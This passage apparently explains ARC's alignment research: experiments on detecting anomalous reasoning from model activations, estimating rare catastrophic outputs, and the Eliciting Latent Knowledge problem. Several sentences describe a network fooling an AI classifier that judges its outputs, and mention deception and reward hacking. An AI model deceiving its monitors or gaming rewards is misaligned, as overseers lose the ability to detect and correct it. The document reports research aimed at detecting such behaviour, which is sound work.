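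It is also unclear what the successful detectors were responding to. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on questions where both characters give the same answer (0.83) than on those where they differ (0.79). This could be a good sign, since a detector of unusual reasons should flag Bob's rule even when it happens to give the right answer. But a detector that responded to some other trace of Bob-like names would show the same pattern. On modular addition, detection worked well with Mistral even though the model's answers barely differed between the two kinds of character.

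Most of the detectors that used activations succeeded and failed in the same cases. Their scores correlated at 0.97 or more with the Mahalanobis scores and depended heavily on whether a straight boundary separated the two kinds of prompt. They are therefore closer to ordinary anomaly detection on activations than to the explanations ARC wanted. The detectors based on how the answer depended on parts of the model were more distinct, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed. Simple combinations of the two kinds didn't help. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful as weak detectors when little is at stake, but aren't ready for cases where a miss would be disastrous.

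### From reasons to rare failures

Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on the more concrete goal of estimating a network's rate of catastrophic behavior more accurately than by running it on random inputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one case. Someone who understood this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results.

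ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that given a suitable explanation, an algorithm can always estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to use. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a first success on multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network. Its estimates beat sampling when the network is wide and has random weights, without running the network on any input. The method refines one that sometimes gave impossible probabilities in 2022. ARC is still working on extending it to trained networks, which is necessary for any practical use.

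Even a perfect estimate of how often catastrophes occur depends on a definition of catastrophe. In the simplest version of ARC's plan, another AI system classifies the network's outputs as catastrophic or not. ARC acknowledges that a network smarter than this classifier could fool it. This is the same problem as in the SmartVault, except that an AI replaces the human viewer. ARC believes its research can address this problem too, but its recent results concern only the estimate.

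Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to fill this gap. *A Mike's-Eye View*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, describes it as an optional part of the plan that is "mostly on the back burner". The writer thinks it would solve both deception and reward hacking (getting a high reward in unintended ways) if it worked. But he can't say how it would work, and reports that nobody has formulated the idea as a precise conjecture, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

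When ARC posed ELK in 2021, Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem is solvable at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. By the end of 2022, ARC had a new approach and a clearer list of what it lacked, above all a definition of explanation, which is still missing. Whether that was major progress is debatable. Nobody has solved the worst-case problem or proved it unsolvable, so the 50% estimate remains untested.
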